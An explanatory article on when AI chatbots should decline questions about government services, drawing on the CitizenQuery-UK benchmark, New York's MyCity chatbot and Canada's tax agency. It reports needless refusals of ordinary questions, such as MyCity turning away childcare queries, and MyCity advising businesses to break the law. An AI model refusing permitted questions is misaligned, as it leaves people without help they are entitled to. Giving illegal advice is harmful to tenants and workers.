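# When Language Models Should Decline to Answer Questions About Public Services

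## What citizen queries are and what it means to decline one

A citizen query is a question from a member of the public about government rules, guidance or services that affect them, such as whether they qualify for a benefit, when a tax return is due or which visa a spouse needs. People once took these questions to advice bureaux and helplines, and later to search engines and government websites. Many now ask large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generates text from patterns in the large body of writing used to train it. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline. Researchers call declining "abstention", which covers any response that does not give the requested answer, whatever the reason.

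A woman in Glasgow who is pregnant with her first child might ask a chatbot whether she can get the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a one-off payment towards the costs of a new baby. According to the GOV.UK guidance *Sure Start Maternity Grant*, people who live in Scotland cannot get the grant but can apply for a Pregnancy and Baby Payment instead. A correct answer is therefore no, along with the name of the Scottish payment. A fuller answer would add that the payment is £796.65 for a first child and that families can apply from 24 weeks of pregnancy until the baby is six months old, as stated in Social Security Scotland's *Important changes to Best Start Grant Pregnancy and Baby Payment* (2026).

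Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrongly answered with a confident yes when the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, and its collaborators tested it. Someone who believed that answer would apply to the wrong government while the time to claim the right payment ran down. The chatbot could instead decline by saying that it cannot confirm which grants cover Scotland, and give the person the address of mygov.scot and Social Security Scotland's telephone number. They would have to make a call, but they would not be misled. The fallback is whatever a person turns to after a decline, which may be a web page, a helpline, an adviser or nothing at all. Much of the value of declining depends on which of these it is.

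The maternity grant question is a typical citizen query. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) points out that such queries have one authoritative source, the government's own website, so in principle somebody can check the answer. The conditions make them difficult to answer. The grant depends on where the claimant lives, usually on her having no other children under 16, and on her or her partner receiving Universal Credit or another listed benefit, with exceptions for twins, refugees and people who left Afghanistan or Ukraine. A person who does not know the rules cannot know which of these facts to mention. The rules also change. The Scottish payment for a first child was £767.50 until April 2026, and a model that learned the old figure may still give it.

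### Two settings

Many people take their question to a general-purpose chatbot. AdviceUK, a network of free advice services, commissioned a poll of 3,014 people in July 2026 for its report *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026). It found that 35% of UK adults had turned to an AI tool for help with a problem in their lives, such as one involving benefits, housing, money or the law, including 57% of those aged 25 to 34 and 11% of those aged 65 and over. The question covered private debts and disputes as well as dealings with the state, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many people put citizen queries to chatbots.

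A general chatbot is not limited to one subject. It generates answers from its training data and, in some products, web search results. Official guidance is one of many sources it draws on. The Open Data Institute warns that, unless someone configures them to do so, such chatbots do not reliably put government information first, cite their sources or indicate when they lack the information to answer.

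The other setting is an official service that a government builds on a language model and confines to its own published text. The UK's example is GOV.UK Chat, announced as a new part of the GOV.UK app in the government press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (14 May 2026). The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the service uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system first searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question. It then gives the model the question and those passages, and the model writes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat also instructs the model to ignore its earlier training data, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a description of the system by DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry.

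When an official service uses retrieval, it can decline because its search found nothing relevant to answer from, a reason that a chatbot working from memory lacks. Errors are still possible because the search can return the wrong passage or the model can misread the right one, so a service may also have guardrails. These are separate checks that block a question before the model answers it or an answer before the user sees it.

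GOV.UK guidance explicitly excludes Scotland from the maternity grant, so a service that draws on it has good grounds to tell the woman in Glasgow that she can't claim it. But the guidance refers readers to a separate site, mygov.scot, for details of the Scottish payment, and the service would do better to send her there than to guess.

### The forms a decline can take

Sometimes a service declines a question because its designers have excluded the subject. When Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, it replied that it could not give advice. Its rules forbid it to act as a professional tax adviser. A refusal based on policy does not show whether the model could have answered correctly, whereas "I don't know" indicates a limit in its knowledge.

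Asking for a missing fact is a less obvious way to decline. In the Open Data Institute's tests, Qwen3-32B advised a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment, the UK's system of personal tax returns. It should have asked what legal form the charity took, because that determines which return the charity owes and when. Pete Kowalczyk, of the government's AI Studio team, studied conversation logs from a RAG system connected to all GOV.UK content and similarly reports, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, that a system which jumps straight to an answer can misinterpret what the user needs. The builders of GOV.UK Chat have since enabled it to ask clarifying questions, as the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes. This kind of decline should last for one turn of the conversation, so a test that looks only at the first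 reply will miss the answer that follows.

Correcting a false premise is harder to classify. Suppose the woman in Glasgow had asked how to claim the maternity grant instead of whether she could. She would be wrongly assuming that she could claim it, and a helpful reply would correct that assumption and leave out the instructions. The reply might be worded almost exactly like the right answer to her original question. Yet Majithia and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it points out a mistaken assumption without answering the question. So some responses recorded as abstentions help the person as much as any answer could.

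A referral sends the person to the fallback, either alone or alongside any other kind of decline. In a partial answer, the model answers the parts it can support and withholds the rest. For example, a service might tell someone they can't get the maternity grant but refer them to the Scottish site for the amount of the Scottish payment.

Researchers disagree about whether an answer with a disclaimer counts as declining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, lists cautious answers with disclaimers among the forms of declining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, also defines abstention broadly enough to include responses that communicate caveats. Majithia and colleagues treat an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, arguing that disclaimers are good practice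 and appear throughout GOV.UK.

The narrower definition is better for citizen queries. "The grant is available in Scotland, but check with an adviser" still gives the woman in Glasgow a false statement that she can act on, and the warning may not stop her. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), some users of an early GOV.UK Chat pilot underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because of the credibility of the GOV.UK brand. The warning can also shift responsibility to the user. A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty, and Which? thinks the error is unlikely to serve as an excuse because the app keeps telling users to check. However, if the model withholds a conclusion because it cannot tell whether a rule applies in Scotland, it has declined on that point.

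The measured decline rate depends on how a decline is defined. Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to label each response as an answer or a decline. If the judge's instructions count every caveat as a decline and are applied literally, a service that attaches a warning to each answer would be recorded as never answering.

### Three grounds for declining

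The form of a decline is separate from the reason for it. Wen and colleagues group the reasons into three categories: the query, the model's confidence and human values. A query may be ambiguous or incomplete, or may ask for something no person or model could know. Even if the query is clear, the model may be likely to get it wrong. Finally, an accurate answer may still be improper, for example because it would endanger someone's safety or privacy or require the model to offer personal opinions.

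The survey turns this into a rule based on three scores, each from 0 to 1. For a question *x* and a draft answer *y*, *a(x)* measures how answerable the question is, *c(x, y)* measures the model's confidence in the draft, and *h* measures how well the question and the draft accord with human values. If any score is 0, the system declines outright, and if all are 1, it answers in full. Between those extremes, a function *M* combines the scores. The designer of the service chooses *M*, which might be a weighted average or a set of cut-offs. The framework doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers a question about someone's housing costs, so whoever runs the service has to decide.

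Services usually make this decision with a confidence threshold, declining to answer when the estimated chance of being right falls below it. How well this works depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers 80% confidence, about eighty of them will be correct. If a model is overconfident, some of its wrong answers will pass even a strict threshold.

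Even a confident model should not give a definite answer to some questions. Kirichenko and colleagues identify six situations where this applies, setting aside refusals on policy or safety grounds, and citizen queries include examples of all six. Nobody knows what the State Pension will be worth in 2060. A question about how to claim the maternity grant in Glasgow rests on a false premise, and the £767.50 figure for the Scottish payment is out of date. Whether an appeal is worth the worry depends partly on the person's values. The charity that leaves out its legal form has given too little context, and someone who types only "how do I renew it?" has not made their intent clear. Several of these queries call for a clarifying question or a correction, so a service that can only refuse will handle them badly.

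### A hundred questions

Whether declining helps depends on which questions the model declines. Suppose a service receives 100 questions and would get 80 right and 20 wrong if it answered them all. It declines 20 of them, as follows.

| What the model's answer is, or would have been | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and proper to give | 72 | 8 (needless refusals) | 80 |
| Wrong, or without any basis | 8 | 12 (justified abstentions) | 20 |
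| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which the model declines, here 20%. Coverage is the share that get an answer, here 80%. (The 88% "answer rate" that the Government Digital Service reports for GOV.UK Chat is coverage among questions within the service's scope.) Selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. A justified abstention is a decline on a question that the model would have got wrong or had no basis to answer, and a needless refusal is a decline on one that it could have answered correctly and properly. Of the 20 declines here, 12 were justified because the model would have answered wrongly, and 8 were needless.

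Now suppose the service declined 20 questions at random. On average, 16 of the declines would be needless and 4 justified, and 16 of the 80 remaining answers would be wrong. Selective risk would be 20%, the same as if the service had declined nothing. The abstention rate is the same in both cases, so the rate alone is not enough to judge whether a service declines well.

Wen and colleagues give formulas for these quantities, but they sort questions by a human label for whether a model ought to decline them, not by what the particular model would have answered. Suppose GOV.UK has a good answer to a question, but the model would have garbled it. If the model declines, their measure of over-caution counts the decline against it, even though declining spared the person a wrong answer. To tell a justified abstention from a needless refusal, a tester needs to know what the model would have answered.

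By the same arithmetic, a low abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right. Two models that never decline both have an abstention rate of zero, even if one gives one wrong answer in 100 and the other gives twenty. Making the first model more cautious might well withhold more good answers than bad ones, while the second model's wrong answers may look as assured as its correct ones. Majithia and colleagues find that general models decline almost no citizen queries, but whether this is harmless or dangerous depends on whether the models are nearly always right. An overall accuracy figure may not settle the matter either, since a model can do very well on the rules for England and much worse on those for Scotland.

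## Weighing a wrong answer against no answer

How many wrong answers a public service should tolerate depends on how much harm they do and how much harm people suffer when the service declines to answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot caused both kinds of harm in little more than two years.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the chatbot in September 2023 so that business owners could check city rules. Early in 2024, reporters from The Markup, which investigates technology, and The City, a local newsroom, tested it and found that it advised businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law forbids shops to do so. It could not give the correct minimum wage. It also answered that landlords do not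 have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, turning such tenants away has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

The reporters tested the chatbot but did not trace its users, so they could not tell how many landlords or employers acted on these answers. If they did, the landlord would risk a penalty, but the tenant would lose a home and the waiter would lose tips, even though neither had used the chatbot.

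Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while the city worked on the problems. The site began telling visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). This warning was odd because the chatbot was meant for checking the law. City staff also improved some answers and appear to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

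By 2025 the chatbot had the opposite problem and was failing to answer questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published that December, describes the technology office's own review of 48 such questions. The chatbot left 23 unanswered, including five about childcare. The audit does not explain how the office picked the 48, so the proportion may not hold for all questions. But the auditors found the same fault in their own checks. When they asked about disposing of business rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information and could only discuss New York City government topics. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It did not answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but did answer one about a "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead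 of "NYC" could also change the outcome. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities, or who speak English as a second language, might be the worst affected.

These refusals were needless, since the chatbot could evidently answer the questions, and they complicate any claim about its accuracy. The technology office put accuracy above 95%. The Comptroller replied that the office had divided by the number of recorded prompts, and that dividing by the number of questions people asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it had marked as having room for improvement. The two sides also disagreed about user ratings, which don't measure how often the chatbot was wrong. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. The Comptroller reported 71% dissatisfaction,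 counting only the rated replies. The office reported about 2%, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put cutting it on a list of ways to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website.

### Who bears the loss

When official advice is wrong, the person who followed it usually bears the loss. In its staff guidance *ADML1200*, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), starts from the position that advice which is wrong in law does not bind it, because it must collect the tax that the law requires. The courts may protect someone who had a "legitimate expectation", meaning that HMRC's own conduct led them to believe they were acting correctly, but the courts will find that HMRC abused its power only in exceptional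 circumstances.

HMRC's *ADML1300* sets six tests, and a taxpayer must meet all of them. They must have made it plain that they wanted fully considered advice and what they would use it for, and they must have provided all the relevant information. The advice must have been clear and unqualified, and the taxpayer must have acted because of it. Applying the law correctly must now cause them real harm or loss, and it must be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. Under HMRC's *ADML2000*, even a taxpayer who meets all six tests is protected only for the past and has to follow the correct rule from then on.

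A chatbot's answer is unlikely to meet these tests. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot answered that no tax would be due. The law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so there may be tax to pay, as LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains. Someone who gave away a house because of that reply would have supplied almost none of the relevant facts, such as what the house cost or who had lived in it. They would also have agreed to terms, published by DSIT, that make users responsible for checking the answers, so it would be hard to argue that the advice was unqualified. The reply might not even count as HMRC's advice, because the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot.

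The remedies for wrong advice from HMRC are slow and expensive. According to Needham's *When HMRC Gives Wrong Advice* (2025), a taxpayer cannot appeal to the tax tribunals on the ground that HMRC misdirected them. They have to complain to HMRC, then ask the Adjudicator to review the complaint, then seek judicial review in the High Court, which Needham calls "ruinously costly". HMRC's *CRG3200* does tell staff to consider financial redress for misleading advice, whether or not the advice is binding.

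Taxpayers also need evidence of what they relied on. *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, suggests keeping notes of phone calls and printouts of webchats. Keeping such evidence is hardest for people who do nothing because of a wrong answer. LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* recommends that they too save a dated copy of the guidance, but someone who believes they owe no tax has little reason to do so. Williamson (2018), in *Traps for the unwary*, observes that mistakes in official guidance may only annoy professional advisers, but can lead people who rely on it alone to miss entitlements or incur penalties.

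Canadians may be even worse off. David Rotfleisch, a tax lawyer quoted by the radio station CJME, says people who file incorrect personal returns after bad advice from a government call centre have no legal recourse.

Under rules like these, the people who decide how cautious a chatbot should be do not bear the consequences of most of its mistakes. A department that counted only its own costs would include the helpline money saved by each chatbot answer but little of the loss from a wrong one. It might not even know how often the chatbot was wrong. In the United States, Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that wrong answers from the tax authority's chat tools could lead people to file incorrect returns. Yet the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the authority's data on chatbot performance unreliable, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping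 Taxpayers?*. Fear of embarrassment pushes departments the other way, towards declining too much, because illegal advice is more newsworthy than a parent giving up on a childcare application.

### What people lose when they get no answer

The Comptroller notes that New York meant the MyCity portal to help low-income residents who qualify for services but do not receive them because applying is complicated and takes time. A chatbot that turns away a question about applying for childcare leaves those residents with the same difficulty. Some people also lose a benefit permanently. The pregnant woman in Glasgow, for example, can no longer claim the Scottish payment if nobody tells her about it before the deadline.

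Most people who get no answer will look for one elsewhere, and for tax questions that often means the telephone. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what they may find there. In the year to March 2025 the Canada Revenue Agency, which administers taxes and some benefits, received more than 32 million calls, and its agents answered just over 10 million. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, twice as long as the year before, and about one in eight waited more than an hour. The agency aimed to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes and managed 18%. Callers abandoned 7.6 million calls. The agency diverted another 8.6 million to an automated service without offering the option of a person. (These are counts of calls, and someone who fails to get through may ring several times.)

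The agency has since hired more staff, and the share of callers it answered reached 70% in early October 2025, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Question Period Note* (2025). Complaints about the agency still rose by 27% in 2025–26, with taxpayers reporting long waits and poor communication (Niari, *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*, 2026).

### How accurate Canada's advisers were

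A long wait might be worth it for a reliable answer. To test how reliable the answers were, the auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025, 17 of them to a dedicated line for the northern territories. They asked at most five general questions, none of which required the agent to open a caller's account, and graded the replies for accuracy and completeness. They also graded a representative sample of 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each area of enquiry.

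| | Individual tax | Benefits | Business tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' test calls: accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Auditors' test calls: complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, account questions: accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The Canada Revenue Agency disputed the significance of the 17% figure, which made headlines. The figure is based on 50 calls, and general enquiries make up only about a fifth of the agency's total, according to its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025). The agency's own monitoring, which covers more than 100,000 recordings a year, put accuracy at 92%.

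The 92% is also open to doubt. When the auditors re-examined 51 of the agency's evaluations, they found that its evaluators had overlooked gaps. The agency had rated every business tax call in that sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and 50% complete. One evaluator had passed a call after assessing only one of the agent's responses, and the others were wrong. Accuracy and completeness together counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly.

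The 92% is the wrong comparison for a chatbot's designer, because most of those calls concerned a caller's own account, which a chatbot limited to published guidance cannot see. The people it turns away will have general questions, and the audit's two sets of results for those are far apart. The auditors' questions may have been harder than the ones callers usually ask. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because if a fifth of the recorded calls were general, each percentage in the row for those calls rests on only about ten calls. A cautious reader would put the agents' accuracy on general individual tax questions between 17% and 50%, which is poor even at the upper end.

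The auditors also put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and to other AI tools publicly available online. Charlie answered two correctly and the other tools five. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that Anthony Housefather, a member of parliament, asked how a specialised government tool could be worse than the average one available to everybody. By then Charlie had cost more than 18 million Canadian dollars and received over 18 million questions.

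Six questions are too few to support strong conclusions. A tool that was right only half the time would still answer at least five of the six correctly about one time in nine. The agency had at one stage measured Charlie's accuracy at 70%, and a chatbot that accurate would answer two or fewer correctly about 7% of the time. So the auditors may have been unlucky with their questions, or the agency's test may have been too easy.

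According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency upgraded Charlie to a generative model in November 2025 and had planned to extend its source material from 6,000 to more than 18,000 web pages. Tests before the release suggested it was about 90% accurate. The agency told parliament that it could not determine exactly how many questions the new version had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. A random sample of a few hundred transcripts would have given a good estimate.

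### A rule for when to answer

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out how to weigh a wrong answer against no answer for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. These machines can reject a character when its identity is too uncertain. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot.

Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to the public, a wrong one costs *W*, and no answer costs *N*, all in the same units. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. If the model answers, the expected result is a gain of *B* with probability *p* and a loss of *W* with probability 1 − *p*. If it declines, the result is a loss of *N*. Answering is therefore better when

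*pB* − (1 − *p*)*W* > −*N*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*W* − *N*)/(*B* + *W*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, then *B* = 1 and *W* = 9. When going without an answer does no harm (*N* = 0), the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. When the harm is 2 (*N* = 2), the threshold falls to 7/10, or 0.7. A model that is 80% sure should decline in the first case and answer in the second.

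These values differ from question to question. A landlord's question about turning away tenants has a high *W*, most of which falls on the tenants. A parent's question about how to apply for childcare has a lower *W* and a substantial *N*. New York's chatbot answered the landlord but did not answer the parent, which is roughly the opposite of what it should do under the rule.

*N* stands for the loss when someone simply goes without. If they turn to an adviser instead, it is better to count what the adviser does for them. Let *q* be the chance that the adviser is right and *D* the cost of the delay. Declining now yields *qB* − (1 − *q*)*W* − *D*, and comparing that with the value of answering gives

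*p* > *q* − *D*/(*B* + *W*).

If there is no delay, the service should answer whenever the model is more likely to be right than the adviser. *B* and *W* drop out because a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it. Delay lowers this threshold by *D*/(*B* + *W*). Keep *B* = 1 and *W* = 9, and suppose the delay does as much harm as a right answer does good, so *D* = 1. With a good adviser who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so a chatbot should still send many doubtful questions to that adviser.

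The Canadian test calls give very different thresholds. For benefits the threshold would be 0.46, so a chatbot no better than the old Charlie, which was right a third of the time, should have passed the question on. For individual tax it would be 0.07, so the chatbot should hardly ever decline. These thresholds depend heavily on which of the auditors' figures one believes. In the recorded calls, agents got 89% of general benefits questions right, which raises the benefits threshold to 0.79.

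Strictly, *q* should be the adviser's accuracy on the questions the model would decline. These questions are probably harder than average for people too, so using the adviser's overall accuracy will tend to set the threshold too high.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule needs a reliable *p*. If a model's confidence is 95% on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, it will pass a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of 2 units per question, whereas declining would lose nothing. Developers can estimate confidence in several ways, such as checking whether repeated answers agree, but none is perfect. Average accuracy can't replace an estimate for each question. The new Charlie, at 90% overall, could be 99% accurate on half of its questions and 81% accurate on the other half. If the phone line were right 89% of the time and answered at once, the chatbot should refer every question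 in the weaker half to it.

The second formula also assumes that people use the fallback, but some will give up. If a share *u* of them go to the adviser and the rest go without, the correct threshold is an average of the thresholds for the two groups, weighted by *u*. With the good adviser, the threshold is 0.85 if everyone uses the fallback and 0.7 if everyone goes without, at a loss of 2. If half of the people give up, it falls to about 0.78. For individual tax in Canada, it rises instead, from 0.07 to about 0.39, because the phone line there is so inaccurate. At 17% accuracy, and with the same delay, the average caller ends up 8.3 units worse off, so people who never get through are better off than those who do. Before setting a threshold as low as 0.07, a government should consider repairing the phone line or having the chatbot link to the relevant page of guidance, which may serve people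 better than either a probable error or a bad call.

Declining also makes the fallback worse, because each person the chatbot sends to the phone lengthens the queue for everyone else, which raises *D*. At worst, the phone line sends people back to an automated service. When Nardi's newspaper asked the new Charlie how much it cost, the chatbot properly declined and recommended contacting the agency. Someone who followed that kind of advice by phone in 2024–25 could have been among the millions of callers whom the agency diverted to an automated service.

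The most doubtful assumption is that an error does equal harm whether an agent or a chatbot makes it. Agents make different mistakes on different days, but a chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer under the government's name, which discourages them from checking. If the losses add up, a thousand copies of one error do no more harm than a thousand separate errors, and the rule still holds. But the harm may grow faster than the number of errors. One landlord who refuses tenants on rental assistance denies a few people a home, while thousands who do so on the city's advice could shut those tenants out of whole neighbourhoods.

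To allow for this, let a chatbot's error cost *W*ₘ and an adviser's error *W*ₕ. The service should then answer when

*p* > (*W*ₘ + *qB* − (1 − *q*)*W*ₕ − *D*)/(*B* + *W*ₘ).

The table keeps *B* = 1, *W*ₕ = 9 and *D* = 1, and compares the case where a chatbot's error does as much harm as an adviser's with the case where it does twice as much harm.

| Fallback | Accuracy (*q*) | Threshold, equal harm | Threshold, chatbot errors twice as costly |
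|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Canadian agents, benefits, recorded calls | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Canadian agents, benefits, test calls | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Canadian agents, individual tax, recorded calls | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Canadian agents, individual tax, test calls | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

If a chatbot's mistakes do twice as much harm, the threshold for answering barely changes when the adviser is good, but it rises a great deal when the adviser is bad, which removes the case for answering almost everything. Even when the alternative is the worst phone line in the table, such a chatbot should decline when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

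Chatbot errors are easier to repair than agents' errors, because a single correction can fix every later answer, whereas retraining thousands of agents takes far longer. But the people who have already had the wrong answer still have to be told. The Canadian auditors found that when the agency's evaluators identified misinformation in a recorded call, nobody acted to correct it with the caller. GOV.UK Chat keeps its logs for 12 months, but according to Which?, the government says it stores them separately from users' login identities. That protects users' privacy, but it would also make it harder to find those the chatbot had misled.

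## Counting how often a model declines

Before a government can decide when a chatbot should decline, it needs to know how the underlying model behaves by default. In February 2026 the Open Data Institute and its partners published CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark for citizen queries. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. The team measured how often 11 models declined, how closely their answers matched GOV.UK and how much they added to it. Anyone testing a model for a public service will face the same choices as this team, and some of them largely determine what the results mean.

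### Building the test

Majithia and colleagues gave the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages to a model, Qwen 2.5 72B. For each page, they told it to invent people who might need the page, write a question for each person and answer it using only the page's text. To make the questions sound human, they based the style on real requests for advice in online forums, mostly Reddit. This produced 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers on subjects from childcare to driving tests. The average question is 120 characters long and the average reference answer 499.

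Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice. The team then adjusted its instructions so that the reference answers would be easier to understand and would not refer people to other authorities unnecessarily.

The team put 7,355 of the questions to seven of the models, but only 500 to the four ChatGPT models because it had limited access to them. All 11 worked from memory, without searching the web. Each question came with details of the person asking, such as their age, income and region, so the models had facts that real people often leave out. The team ran the whole test twice, first with basic instructions alone ("zero-shot") and then with three sample questions and answers added ("few-shot").

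### Recognising a decline

The two runs produced more than 100,000 replies, too many to read, so the team used a classifier, a small language model trained to sort text into categories. The classifier comes from *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests, and gives each reply one of six labels.

| Label | Typical reply | Verdict in CitizenQuery-UK |
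|---|---|---|
| 0. Refusal | "I can't help with that" | Decline |
| 1. Refutes the premise | Points out a mistaken assumption | Decline |
| 2. Dual perspectives | Sets out opposing views | Decline |
| 3. Disclaimer | Warns of possible harm, or recommends an expert | Answer |
| 4. Incapable | "I don't know", or generalities in place of specifics | Decline |
| 5. Answer | Gives the information directly | Answer |

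The classifier also gives a confidence score for each label. The team counted a reply as a decline only if it had one of the four declining labels with a confidence above 0.925, and counted everything else as an answer. This high cut-off reduces the risk of mistaking a good answer for a decline, but makes it more likely that real declines are missed.

The team counts disclaimers as answers because it regards them as good practice, but label 3 also covers replies that recommend consulting an expert. One example from Wang and colleagues only tells the person to contact their doctor or local health department. Majithia and colleagues reworded the label to describe a model that does answer the question, but the classifier had already been trained on the original labels, so the rewording did not change how it sorts replies. If a chatbot told the pregnant woman in Glasgow only to ring Social Security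 Scotland, the classifier might well count that as an answer.

The classifier could make the opposite mistake with label 1, because Wang and colleagues illustrate that label with a bare "No", which is also a correct reply to the woman's question about the maternity grant. Clarifying questions have no label, so the classifier has to assign them one of the six.

### Scoring an answer

Another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then fact-checked the replies classified as answers. It split each reply into separate claims and the reference answer into separate facts, then judged whether those facts supported each claim.

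Let *K* be the number of facts in the reference answer, *C* the number of claims in the reply and *S* the number of claims that the reference supports. Precision is the share of claims with support, *S*/*C*. Recall is the share of the reference that the reply covers, *S*/*K*, with a maximum of 1. The factuality score, called F1@K, combines the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

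The harmonic mean is an average that is low if either part is low, so a model cannot score well by making one safe claim or fifty loose ones. The verbosity measure is *C* − *K*, the number of claims beyond those in the reference.

Suppose the reference answer for the woman in Glasgow contains four facts. She cannot get the maternity grant, she can apply for the Pregnancy and Baby Payment instead, applications open at 24 weeks of pregnancy, and they close when the baby is six months old. If a reply makes six claims and three of them match these facts, its precision is 3/6, its recall is 3/4, its score is 0.6 and its verbosity is 2.

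The score gives every fact the same weight. Another reply might make four claims and get the first three right, but tell her she can apply until the baby's first birthday. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so the reply scores 0.75, even though the error could make her miss the deadline and lose £796.65.

### What the models did

| Model | Questions | Declined, zero-shot | Declined, few-shot | Mean F1@K, zero-shot | Mean F1@K, few-shot | Extra claims, zero-shot |
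|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 7,355 | 0.38% | 1.52% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7,355 | 0.80% | 0.82% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7,355 | 0.22% | 0.48% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 11.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 7,355 | 1.37% | 1.52% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7,355 | 0.71% | 1.58% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7,355 | 0.16% | 0.68% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
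| Qwen3-32B | 7,355 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 500 | 0.40% | 0.00% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.80% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 500 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 500 | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 14.0 |

With basic instructions, every model declined fewer than 2% of questions. Average factuality was fairly high, but individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.33. Every model's median score was above its mean, which happens when most answers score well and a minority score very badly.

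Some of the bad answers could have cost people money. The Open Data Institute reports that GPT-OSS-20B answered that only guardians of a child who has died qualify for Guardian's Allowance. The payment is in fact for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed that could pay for legal proceedings they did not need.

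The models also wrote far more than GOV.UK does, adding between 5 and 17 claims to each answer on average. Each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 8 claims has a 15% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 25 claims has a 40% chance. A model can therefore be cautious by leaving out the claims it is least sure of, but abstention rates don't measure this kind of caution.

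When given the three sample answers, six models became less verbose, and five of those six scored lower on factuality. The Open Data Institute concludes that models become less accurate when forced to be concise, and suggests that they do not prioritise GOV.UK over other sources when they have to be selective. The evidence for this is thin, because the sample answers could have changed more than length and the falls were small, ranging from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Five other models improved, and the average across all 11 fell only from 0.813 to 0.810.

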